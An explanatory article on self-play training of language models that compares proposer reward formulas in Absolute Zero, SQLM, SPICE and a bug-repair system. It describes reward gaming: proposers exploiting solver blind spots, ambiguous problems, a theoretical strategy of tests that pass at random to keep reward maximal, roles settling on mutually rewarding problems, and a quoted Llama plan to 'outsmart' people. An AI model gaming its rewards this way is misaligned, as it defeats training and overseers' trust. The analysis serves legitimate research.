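# When a language model writes the problems it is trained to solve: does it help, exploit or settle with itself?

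## How one model writes problems and then solves them

In self-play training, a large language model practises on problems it writes itself. The model acts as the proposer under one prompt, writing a problem, and as the solver under another, trying to answer it. A training algorithm scores both the problem and the answer, then adjusts the model based on those scores. In many of these systems the two roles share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so an update for one role also changes the other.

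Having a model write its own training problems addresses a shortage of good problems with reliable answers, which take skilled people a long time to write. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a longer-term concern that if models surpass people, they may have little left to learn from problems people write. Its system is the best-known example of a model that trains on its own problems. Self-Questioning Language Models, a system from the same year, goes further by training without a reliable answer key. In both systems, the proposer, which writes the problems, usually earns its reward for those that the solver gets right only some of the time.

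### Learning from answers that a machine can check

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers starts from a fixed list of problems. The model attempts a problem several times, choosing words with some randomness so that the attempts, called rollouts, differ. A checker scores each rollout 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, ignoring the reasoning. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the text of high-scoring rollouts more likely and the text of low-scoring ones less likely.

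Whether a rollout counts as high-scoring depends on a baseline, commonly the average score over all rollouts on the same problem. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout, and how strongly. If two of eight rollouts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58, so each right rollout has a stronger effect on training than each wrong one. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

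The fraction of rollouts that succeed is the solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026), a later self-play system, defines it as

s(x) = (1/k) · [v(x, y₁) + … + v(x, yₖ)]

where x is the problem, y₁ to yₖ are the k rollouts, and v is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. The solve rate is only an estimate of p, the true probability that the solver succeeds. A solver with a one-in-ten chance on some problem will fail all of eight attempts about 43% of the time, and the problem will then look impossible.

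### One training step of Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero draws its problems from programming, because a computer can run a program and so supply the answer. Each problem comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Here is a small program of the kind that would do:

```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

For example, a program might add up the odd numbers in a list, so the input [3, 4, 5] gives the output 8. The system makes three types of task from this triplet by hiding the program, the input or the output.

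In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input [3, 4, 5] and must predict the output. In abduction, it sees the program and the output 8 and must find an input that produces it. The checker runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with 8, so it also accepts [1, 7]. In induction, the solver doesn't see the program. It sees some pairs of inputs and outputs, such as [3, 4, 5] with 8 and [2, 6] with 0, and a short message about the function, and must write code that produces the right output for each input. The checker holds back half of the pairs, so code that only lists the visible cases fails.

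A training step begins with the proposer. For deduction and abduction, its prompt contains six triplets from a store of earlier ones and instructs it to write a new program and input that differ from them. The prompt describes the problem as an I.Q. test for a "test subject" and lists difficulty of prediction among the criteria for a good problem. For induction, the proposer receives a program already in the store and writes a set of inputs and the message. Zhao and colleagues started the store with a single triplet, a function that returns its input unchanged, and had the base model write the next few hundred before any training.

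Next, a Python executor runs each proposed program. The program must finish without an error, return something, avoid a list of forbidden modules that could harm the machine or introduce randomness, and give the same output on a second run. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), an analysis of such loops, uses the term "data gate" for this kind of filter, which decides which problems may enter training. Problems that pass go into the store, regardless of the reward the proposer later gets for them. Because the executor computes the output, the proposer never has to supply an answer and can write problems it could not solve.

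The solver then attempts each new problem eight times, and the fraction of attempts that succeed determines the proposer's reward. This "learnability reward" is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise, it increases as the success rate falls. A proposal that fails the executor's checks earns a negative reward. For its own training, the solver makes one attempt per problem and receives 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an incorrectly formatted answer.

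Each problem gets only one training rollout, so the baseline can't be an average over several attempts at the same problem. Zhao and colleagues instead compute a separate average and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of role and task type, over batches of 64. The algorithm therefore compares a predicted output only with other predicted outputs, and a proposed induction problem only with other proposed induction problems. With a single baseline, all the work on whichever task type happened to score well would look good. The algorithm then updates one set of parameters on all six kinds of text together.

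The formal objective of the system shows how entangled the roles are. In slightly shortened form, training looks for parameters θ that maximise

E[ r_propose(τ, π_θ) + λ · r_solve(y, y*) ]

where τ is a proposed task, y the solver's answer, y* the executor's answer, π_θ the model with parameters θ, and λ a weight between the two rewards. The parameters write the task and the answer, and they also determine the solve rate on which the proposer's reward depends. In principle, then, θ could raise the proposer's reward by making the solver worse. The actual update does not follow that route. It treats the solve rate as a plain number attached to the text of the problem, and makes the text of well-paid problems more likely. Any effect on the solver is a side effect of using the same parameters, though it may still be a large one.

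### How much the loop improved the model

The main experiments used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Zhao and colleagues tested each model on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks that the training loop had not used. The seven-billion-parameter coding model rose from 56.6% to 61.6% in coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics, which raised its overall average from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics and science problems, averaged 48.6%. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 10.2 with seven and 13.2 with fourteen. A Llama model with eight billion parameters gained only 3.2 points.

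The larger gain came in mathematics, even though every training problem was about code. But the coding model's mathematics score started low, and the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.0 on the same tests without self-play. The loop may therefore partly have brought out skill that this family of models already has. Some of the tests are also very small. One more right answer on either of the two AIME competition exams raises the score on that exam by 3.3 points.

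*CompassPlay*, a later study, includes a rerun of Absolute Zero's reward on the same coding model, with three random seeds and a different set of benchmarks. The coding average rose from 46.6% to 56.9% and the mathematics average from 40.5% to 47.7%, with standard deviations across seeds of about one point or less, so the improvement is repeatable. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compares the trained models with their untrained originals, giving each many attempts at every test problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many, the original models caught up and came out slightly ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin. On this evidence, self-play mostly taught the models to solve in fewer attempts the problems they could already solve with many,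 which is useful but less than acquiring new abilities. Chae and colleagues tested only the models with three and seven billion parameters.

### Self-Questioning Language Models: a topic and a vote

Absolute Zero relies on a machine to supply the right answer. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked in *Self-Questioning Language Models* whether a model could manage without one. Their system, SQLM, gives the proposer only a description of a topic, with no example problems and no store of earlier ones. For arithmetic, the prompt asks for a three-digit problem with numbers that look unpredictable, and tells the model not to solve it. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer and solver share weights.

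Chen and colleagues use a majority vote to judge answers instead of having the proposer write a solution with each problem. Both roles come from the same network and are equally prone to error, so they see no reason to trust one over the other. The solver answers each problem four times, and each answer receives 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This self-agreement reward uses no information from outside the model. The proposer receives 1 if the largest group of matching answers has two or three members, and 0 if all four answers agree or all differ.

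For programming the system can do somewhat better, because running a program against tests is easier than writing it. The proposer writes a problem and five unit tests, each an input with its expected output. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all. No one verifies the proposer's expected outputs. If one of the five is wrong, a perfect program scores 0.8 and the proposer earns its full reward for a defective problem.

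Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic and algebra, and the coding version of that model on programming. They updated the proposer every five steps, the interval that worked best overall. For arithmetic and algebra, they also ran a control that rewarded the solver for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not the answer was correct.

| Test | Before training | After self-play | Control: reward for format only |
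|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication (4,096 problems) | 0.791 | 0.948 ± 0.009 | 0.826 ± 0.079 |
| Linear equations (100 problems) | 0.440 | 0.600 ± 0.010 | 0.553 ± 0.015 |
| Codeforces programming problems (123 problems) | 0.320 | 0.391 ± 0.019 | not applicable |

The multiplication result is the strongest of the three because the test is large and the control achieved only about a fifth of the gain. In algebra, the control achieved about 70% of the gain, which suggests that much of what the model learned there was how to present an answer. The Codeforces gain is about nine problems. Each figure for a trained model is the average of three runs' best accuracy at any point in 100 training steps, and using each run's peak inflates the figure slightly.

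The proposer's sample problems get harder as training proceeds. At the start it wrote 563 + 247 − 189. After ten steps it wrote 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and after twenty, 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver's published answer to the last problem is 235, because the solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3. The correct value is about 235.69. The example does not show whether 235 was also the majority answer, but if it was, training rewarded the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when a model keeps arriving at the same wrong answer, a vote among its own rollouts cannot correct it.

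### From two agents to one

The idea of one learner setting tasks for another is older than its use with language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, described a game between two agents, Alice and Bob, who take turns at controlling one body in a simulated world. Alice sets a task by doing something, for instance moving through a maze and switching off a light. Bob must then undo what she did or, in worlds that allow a reset, repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step he takes. Alice earns

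R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the steps that Alice and Bob took and γ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B counts as whatever remained of the episode after Alice's turn. Take an episode of 80 steps in which he fails. Alice earns 60γ if she used 10 steps, because Bob then used 70, but only 20γ if she used 30. The best-paid task is therefore the simplest one that Bob cannot do, and such a task is also a good next lesson.

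They also argued that, in small deterministic worlds, if neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour while the other stays the same, Bob must know the quickest way between any two states. If he were slow somewhere, Alice could take the quick way herself, set that as the task and be rewarded for the difference between their times. The argument requires Alice and Bob to be separate, so that one can change while the other doesn't. In the experiments, they were two networks with the same design but different parameters.

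Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) kept that separation when they brought the game to a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. They gave Alice 5 points whenever Bob failed to rearrange objects as she had, and none when he succeeded. This simple reward was safe because Alice had just shown that the arrangement was possible. Bob could also learn by imitating her movements on the goals he had missed. SQLM's proposer doesn't show that its problems can be solved, so if it were rewarded for every failure, gibberish would get the same reward as a hard question. The language-model versions therefore give no reward for problems that defeat the solver every time.

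Once a single network plays both Alice and Bob, we can no longer use the old argument to predict what the proposer will do. There are three broad possibilities.

The proposer may help the solver by writing problems a little beyond what the solver can do reliably. Once the solver masters them, the proposer no longer earns reward for them and has to find harder ones. Chae and colleagues saw problems in Absolute Zero grow harder as training went on. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to pose and solve optimisation problems. They argue that shared weights are an advantage here, since practice at either writing sound problems or solving them makes the model better at both.

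The proposer may exploit the solver's weaknesses. It earns rewards for problems the solver gets right inconsistently, whether or not practice fixes the errors, so it can keep producing traps, ambiguities and tedious calculations that teach nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the two roles as mildly adversarial, because when one earned more the other often earned less. They also quote output from the Llama model, acting as proposer, that describes a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function to "outsmart" machines and people. The prompt had asked for a hard I.Q. test, which makes the passage weaker evidence of exploitation.

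The two roles may also settle on problems that earn both of them reward but leave neither with much to learn. This could happen in Absolute Zero through the proposed programs, some of which had comments explaining the code or global variables that gave away the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments, performance fell markedly, and it fell again when they removed the variables, so they left both in. They suggest that the comments served as hints that made otherwise impossible problems solvable.

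## What a learnability reward pays for

Which of these outcomes is likely depends first on what the proposer is rewarded for. Zhao and colleagues describe the learnability reward as the expected improvement in the model after it trains on a problem. Measuring that directly would require training on the problem and testing the result, as some later systems do. Absolute Zero instead uses the share of rollouts that fail, which takes much less compute to measure, but a problem can score well this way without improving the model at all.

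### The formulas

For a valid problem, Absolute Zero's proposer earns

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

where s is the solve rate. With eight rollouts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for the hardest problem that the solver doesn't fail every time.

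Other rewards peak in the middle. The simplest is

r = s(1 − s)

which is largest when half the rollouts succeed. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses the word "learnability" for the same quantity computed from the true probability, p(1 − p). It is zero at both ends, where every advantage is zero if each problem has its own baseline. The case for a peak in the middle is weaker. The paper cites a proof that a basic reinforcement learning algorithm improves most where p(1 − p) is largest, but notes that the proof needs a very simplified setting and strong assumptions.

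A toy model shows why problems with a middling solve rate look best for training. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the probability of solving a problem, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), and a training step of size η along that slope raises p by about η · [p(1 − p)]², which is greatest at p = 0.5. But a real model doesn't have a separate parameter for each problem. Problems also differ in how much the model improves with practice on them and in whether that practice carries over to new problems, and the solve rate doesn't measure either.

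The zero-advantage argument also doesn't quite apply to Absolute Zero, whose baseline is an average over a batch of different problems. A wrong answer to a problem the solver never solves still gets a negative advantage, so training makes that answer less likely without showing which answer is right.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, built a reward on the same variance. Their model writes a question and answer from a document, then tries to answer the question without seeing the document. For a valid question the proposer earns

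r = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02), with V = s(1 − s)

This is 1 when half the rollouts succeed and about 0.04 when all or none do. An invalid question costs the proposer 0.1.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, kept the shape of Absolute Zero's reward but added penalties. Their model plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. A bug that fails the consistency checks earns −1, and a valid one earns

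r = 1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1, and r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1

with α set to 0.8. For valid bugs this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1 + α, minus α, so it ranks them in exactly the same order. The penalty only changes how a valid bug compares with an invalid one.

SQLM has no answer key for arithmetic and algebra, so its reward depends on agreement. If m is the size of the largest group of matching answers among n rollouts, the proposer earns

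r = 1 if 1 < m < n, and r = 0 otherwise

Chen and colleagues' printed formula has a lower limit of 0, so it would also reward a problem on which all the answers differ, but their description of the experiments makes clear that such a problem gets no reward.

The older games between two agents paid the proposer for failure. Averaged over several attempts and scaled to a maximum of 1, the reward that Plappert and colleagues gave Alice is

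r = 1 − s for every s

with no exception at s = 0. *Survive or Collapse* writes the proposer's reward in its language-model experiments in this form too. None of the solve-rate formulas for language models includes a deduction for the proposer's own effort, as Alice's reward did in the game that Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed.

### Four problems and what they earn

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each of four problems of the kind that Absolute Zero uses.

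The first problem is to compute 7 // 2, which is whole-number division in Python. The solver correctly answers 3 every time, so it has mastered this problem. Another problem is to trace a short loop. The solver gets the output right in two rollouts and miscounts in the other six, so the loop is a partial weakness.

The next problem is to evaluate −7 // 2. Python rounds down, so the right answer is −4, but this solver always rounds towards zero and answers −3 all eight times. This is a blind spot, meaning that the solver is consistently wrong and its answers show no uncertainty.

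The last is an induction problem, in which the solver must write a function from examples. The solver is shown that 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4, and the only message is "transforms a number". In the held-back examples, 3 gives 9. Two rollouts square the number and pass, while six double it and fail. Both rules fit the examples the solver was shown, so the problem is ambiguous. Absolute Zero's checks would accept it, because Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the message.

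The table gives the proposer's reward for each problem, calculated here from the published formulas. The SQLM row extends that method's four-way vote to eight rollouts and counts programs that compute the same function as matching answers.

| Proposer reward | Mastered (8 of 8 right) | Partial weakness (2 of 8) | Blind spot (0 of 8, same wrong answer) | Ambiguous (2 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: 1 − s, zero at both ends | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
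| Self-play SWE-RL, α = 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.55 | −0.8 | 0.55 |
| Variance: s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| SQLM: partial agreement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Solver failure: 1 − s everywhere | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Every learnability reward gives the blind spot the lowest score a valid problem can get. Only the reward for failure favors it, giving it the highest score. Absolute Zero's executor guarantees that a right answer exists, much as Alice's demonstrations did, but it gives the same guarantee for a calculation far too long for any model to do without running the code. The solve rate is zero for both that calculation and −7 // 2, so a formula that gives no reward for the first also gives none for the second, which a single correction might fix.

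This doesn't keep blind spots out of training altogether. Absolute Zero still stores such problems, so the solver may practise on −7 // 2 if the proposer happens to write it, but the proposer gets no reward for writing more like it. The proposer does get some reward when a blind spot is nearly total. If the solver gets a problem right 2% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds in about 15% of trials, and the proposer's average reward is 0.13.

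SQLM has a further difficulty, because the reward depends only on whether answers match. Both 7 // 2 and −7 // 2 produce eight matching answers, so the proposer earns nothing for either and the solver gets full marks for both. The same confusion affects problems on which the answers are split. Suppose a problem attracts only one wrong answer. With SQLM's usual four rollouts, the proposer's expected reward is

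1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

which is 0.34 both for a problem that the solver gets right 90% of the time and for one that it gets wrong 90% of the time. In the second case the majority vote will usually train the solver towards the wrong answer.

The columns for the partial weakness and the ambiguous problem are identical in every row. Practice on the loop could teach the solver to trace loops, while practice on the ambiguous function can only teach it to guess which function the proposer tends to choose. Changing the shape of the reward can't separate the two problems because their solve rates are the same. An executor doesn't solve this either. In *Survive or Collapse*, rewards checked by an executor became uninformative once ambiguous programs filled the training pool. *CompassPlay* starts from the related point that equally difficult problems can exercise different skills and so differ in training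 value.

Even a well-posed problem with a partial solve rate may teach nothing. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models on existing mathematics problems with known answers. They examined problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time, excluding those it never solved during training. The model improved steadily on some of these problems, but its solve rate on others stayed below 10% even though it had been rewarded for correct answers to them. Among the problems that fell into the same group in three separate runs, between 41% and 54% showed this lack of improvement, depending on the model. The result covers only very hard problems, so it doesn't give the proportion among problems solved a quarter or half of the time, but it does show that an occasional success doesn't prove the solver can learn.

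### The difficulty that earns most

On paper, Absolute Zero's proposer should aim for one success in eight. But the proposer can't choose the solve rate, only write a problem with some true probability of success p, and a very hard problem will often produce no successes and earn nothing. The expected reward takes this risk into account. Worked here from the published formula for n rollouts, it is

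R(p) = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the average failure rate. The second removes the payment of 1 that a problem with no successes would otherwise receive, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability of that happening. No correction is needed at s = 1, where 1 − s is already zero. Setting the slope of R to zero gives n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1, and so

best p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1))

| Rollouts per problem | Best p | Expected reward at best p | Chance that every rollout fails |
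|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 5% |

The number of rollouts sets the target difficulty as well as the amount of computing. Going from eight rollouts to sixteen shifts the highest reward from problems solved about one time in four to those solved about one time in six, with no change to the formula. The variance reward, by contrast, has an expected value of p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n, which peaks at p = 0.5 for any number of rollouts.

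The value of p that SQLM rewards most depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. With four rollouts, if all wrong answers are the same, the proposer's reward is highest at p = 0.5, where the vote is as likely to favour the wrong answer as the right one. If no two wrong answers match, the reward is highest at a p of about 0.63. In both cases, SQLM's reward favours easier problems than Absolute Zero's would with four rollouts.

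Wei and colleagues did a similar calculation for their penalised reward with eight rollouts and put the best p at around 0.2. Since that reward is a rescaled version of Absolute Zero's, its exact optimum is also 0.26, whatever the value of α. They also showed how a proposer with enough freedom could keep p at the optimum indefinitely. If it writes the tests, it can include one that passes at random with the optimal probability. If the tests must be deterministic, it can make the result depend on a scrambled version of the solver's code, so that different solutions pass or fail as if by chance. The solver then cannot improve, and the proposer gets the highest expected reward on every problem. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical strategy and didn't report their model using it.

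The expected reward is fairly flat near its peak. With eight rollouts, any p between about 0.16 and 0.40 gives at least 90% of the maximum. Individual rewards are also noisy, because at p = 0.25 the solve rate from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.15. A proposer will therefore need many examples to learn which features make a problem slightly too easy or too hard.

This may be why changing the reward had so little effect in one system. Wei and colleagues tried a version that ignored the solve rate and gave 1 for a bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for one that didn't. It did almost as well as the full reward. They suggest that the proposer learns too little from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard.

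Two other comparisons of Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a success rate of one half gave opposite results. Liu and colleagues tested four proposer rewards on the same four-billion-parameter model, which averaged 35.8% on outside tests before training. Its average rose to 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward, 44.9% with SPICE's variance reward, 41.4% with a reward for any question the solver got right sometimes but not always, and 43.6% with a reward for questions on which half the answers matched the most common one. They conclude that a balanced success rate is best and that 1 − s rewards difficulty rather than learning value. But when Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's reward with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which also peaks at one half, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

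The source of the answers may explain the disagreement. In SPICE, the model extracts the answer from a document, and it can extract the wrong one or write a question that makes little sense without the text. A very low solve rate will often mean a bad question, so rewarding solve rates near one half avoids some bad questions. In Absolute Zero, an executor computes the answer, so a low solve rate is more often a sign of real difficulty. Neither paper tested this explanation, but the results suggest that no single target solve rate is best for all systems.

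### What a single agent would do with both rewards

So far we have assumed that the proposer maximises only its own reward, but Absolute Zero's formal objective adds the proposer's and solver's rewards together. A model that maximised this sum would behave quite differently from a proposer whose reward is 1 − s.

Take a problem with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1. The proposer earns 1 − s. The solver earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, so its average reward is s, which the objective multiplies by the weight λ. Worked here from the published formulas, the total is

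(1 − s) + λs = 1 + (λ − 1)s

Harder problems give a higher total if λ is below 1, and easier ones do if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the total is 1 for every problem the solver gets right at least some of the time, and lower for a problem it never gets right. For a mastered problem, the whole total comes from the solver's side.

Allowing for the luck of the rollouts breaks this tie. With λ = 1 the expected total is

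1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is simply the probability that at least one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts it is 0.91 at p = 0.26, 0.996 at p = 0.5 and exactly 1 at p = 1. An agent that maximised the joint objective would therefore have a slight preference for problems it had already mastered. The preference becomes strong once Absolute Zero's penalty of −0.5 for a wrong answer is included. The total for a partly solved problem is then 0.5 + 0.5s, so the loop that the solver traces correctly in two of eight rollouts yields 0.625, against 1 for 7 // 2.

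The proposer's and solver's rewards sum differently in other systems. In the bug-repair system, the solver earns 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the two rewards sum to (1 − α)s, or 0.2s, for a partly solved bug, which again slightly favours easy problems. Liu and colleagues define SPICE's objective as the plain sum of the two rewards. With eight rollouts, that sum is highest at five successes (1.61, compared with 1.04 for a mastered question), so a single agent maximising it would still choose questions it sometimes got wrong.

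None of these systems actually trains its model by following the joint objective all the way. If Absolute Zero did, each piece of text would get credit for its effect on both rewards. Zhao and colleagues instead compute advantages separately for each role, which leaves out half of the credit:

| | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the problem | counts | left out |
| Text of the answers | left out | counts |

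Both omissions matter. If the problem text were also credited with the solver's reward, the proposer would gain from writing easier problems, and at λ = 1 it would have no incentive to write hard ones. If the answer text were also credited with the proposer's reward, training would encourage the solver to fail, since each failure on a partly solved problem raises 1 − s. At λ = 1 this would cancel nearly all of the solver's incentive to succeed, leaving only a sixteenth of it for a problem with p = 0.5 and eight rollouts.

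In the actual update, the solver gets no reward for failing, and the proposer gets none when the solver succeeds. For a partly solved problem, the basic rewards of the two roles always add up to 1, so what one gains the other loses. This constant sum makes the joint objective flat, but the roles still compete because each is credited separately. Wei and colleagues describe the same opposition in their system, where the solver benefits from easier bugs and the bug-writing role benefits from harder ones, up to the point where the solver always fails.

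Computing the advantages separately also makes λ irrelevant if it only multiplies the solver's rewards. Absolute Zero divides each role's advantages by their own standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. The update therefore trains one network as two players with opposed rewards, and the reward formulas don't determine whether the side effects of sharing parameters help or hurt.

### Telling help, exploitation and settling apart

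We can't tell from the rewards alone which of the three outcomes has occurred. A proposer with reward 1 − s gets the same reward, 0.75, for the loop and the ambiguous function. To tell the outcomes apart, we need held-out accuracy, the solver's accuracy on problems from outside self-play.

A proposer helps if training on its problems raises the solver's accuracy on held-out problems more than the same amount of training on an untrained proposer's problems does. The comparison is needed because a solver may improve by training on almost any reasonable set of problems. A proposer exploits the solver if it shifts towards problems that the solver fails more often than held-out problems on the same topics. The proposer and solver settle if both keep getting high rewards while held-out accuracy stays flat or falls.

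By these definitions, a proposer can exploit and help at once. For example, on a held-out test of 1,000 programming questions, a solver might get 80% of 900 ordinary questions right but only 25% of the 100 that involve nested loops, for an overall score of 74.5%. A proposer that writes only nested-loop problems exploits this weakness, and with eight rollouts per problem its average reward is 0.65, very close to the maximum. But if practice raises the solver's accuracy on nested loops to 85%, the overall score rises to 80.5%. The proposer's average reward for these problems then drops to about 0.15, so it must target a different weakness to get a high reward again.

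If the proposer had written ambiguous functions that the solver passed 25% of the time, the proposer would have earned the same 0.65 reward. The held-out score would have stayed at 74.5%, because the solver had no missing skill to learn. If the proposer also kept changing the intended function, the solve rate would stay low and the proposer would keep earning the reward. Harmful exploitation therefore differs from teaching in whether practice removes the weakness and whether the improvement carries over to other problems.

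SPICE provides some evidence that the proposer and solver improved together. Liu and colleagues gave a solver from step 200 of training questions from successively later versions of the proposer, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%, so the proposer had become better at finding questions that this solver failed. They also gave questions from the step-200 proposer to later versions of the solver, whose pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The model also improved on outside tests over the course of training, though more slowly when the proposer wasn't trained. Faulty questions could account for some of the fall to 35%, but the gain on outside tests means that the model was learning something from the questions as a whole.

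Settling depends on whether any problem gives both roles a high reward. Absolute Zero's basic rewards leave little room for this, because on a partly solved problem any reward one role gains is lost by the other. SQLM leaves much more room. When three of four answers match, the proposer gets the full reward of 1 and the solver averages 0.75, for a total of 1.75. When all four match, the total is only 1. The combined reward is therefore highest on problems where most but not all answers match, and it is just as high when the three matching answers are wrong.

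## What a proposer can know about the solver's weaknesses

To exploit the solver, a proposer has to find problems that the solver tends to get wrong. Sharing weights with the solver doesn't guarantee that it can find them, even though whatever causes the solver's mistakes is also present in the proposer. Similarly, someone who has misread a word all their life will probably misread it again, but couldn't put it on a list of words they misread.

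A proposer might come to target the solver's weaknesses in three ways. The model might be able to state which problems it will fail before it tries them. It might show signs of weakness only while solving a problem, for instance by giving its own answer a low probability. Or the proposer might learn through training which kinds of problem earn high rewards, which a separate model with its own weights could also learn. Sharing weights therefore gives the proposer an advantage only if the model can foresee its own failures, or if the signs that appear during solving somehow influence the problems it writes.

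### Asking a model for a question it will fail

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked language models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, supply the correct answer and explain why they expected to fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they answered correctly when tested on them. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, explaining that it would have to recall precise digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which of several fruits called berries is not botanically a berry.

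This was a follow-up to a larger study, and Ezra and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so we don't know how often models fail at the task. The instructions also made the task harder than the proposer's job in Absolute Zero. A model that has to supply the right answer will tend to choose questions it can answer, and it can't deliberately choose one it is mistaken about. Still, the models' explanations were poor guides to their own weaknesses, because they cited rare digits and popular misconceptions, which might trip up any language model but didn't cause these models to fail.

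In the main study, 15 models did somewhat better at ranking questions. Each model saw four questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, along with their answers, and ranked the questions from easiest to hardest for itself. Ezra and colleagues counted a question as harder if the model got it wrong, and broke ties by the length of the model's answer. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the larger models answered most of the questions correctly. At an accuracy of 80% to 88%, with mistakes spread at random, the tie-break would decide between two-thirds and four-fifths of all pairs. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can predict which questions need longer answers, and a different model might predict that just as well.

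A proposer that set traps would also need to foresee how a small change to a problem affects the solver. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. When the problem included a remark that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset is 497 pounds, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. In a separate session, both models predicted that the remark would not change their answer, because they would trust the arithmetic.

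### Hard for every model, or hard for this one

A model that correctly predicts its own failure may be relying on what is hard for models in general rather than on self-knowledge. Any capable model can guess that long multiplications are harder than short ones, and a proposer with separate weights could use that knowledge equally well. Sharing weights with the solver helps the proposer only if it can predict weaknesses of its own that it couldn't infer from what is hard for models in general.

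Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, devised a test that separates the two. They used 12,855 questions from 19 existing benchmarks to study 27 open and 6 proprietary vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They sorted the questions into 13 kinds of task, such as counting objects and reading text, and scored the models' predictions on the 11 kinds on which the models could be ranked reliably.

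Kim and Moon showed each model a one-sentence definition of a kind of task and two examples before it answered any test questions. They asked it to predict what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right, and averaged its predictions over three wordings. The main results cover 26 of the open models, leaving out one that too often failed to follow the answer format.

Of these 26 models, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the models predicted 84% and achieved 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated theirs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 18 points below its actual accuracy and Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points below. A model could also predict its overall accuracy well but be wrong about a particular skill. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and achieved 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in high-resolution images, where it scored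 94%.

For a proposer, knowing which kinds of task are harder matters more than knowing the overall level of accuracy. Kim and Moon compared every pair of seven kinds, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' predictions were right about which kind was harder in 52% of cases, barely better than chance. Using the average accuracy of the other open models gave the right answer in 94%, and no open model's own predictions did as well as that. More accurate models were no better at this than weaker ones. When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, the models chose correctly only 42% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose predictions beat the average of other models, by 85% to 70%, but its direct choices were right only 49% of the time.

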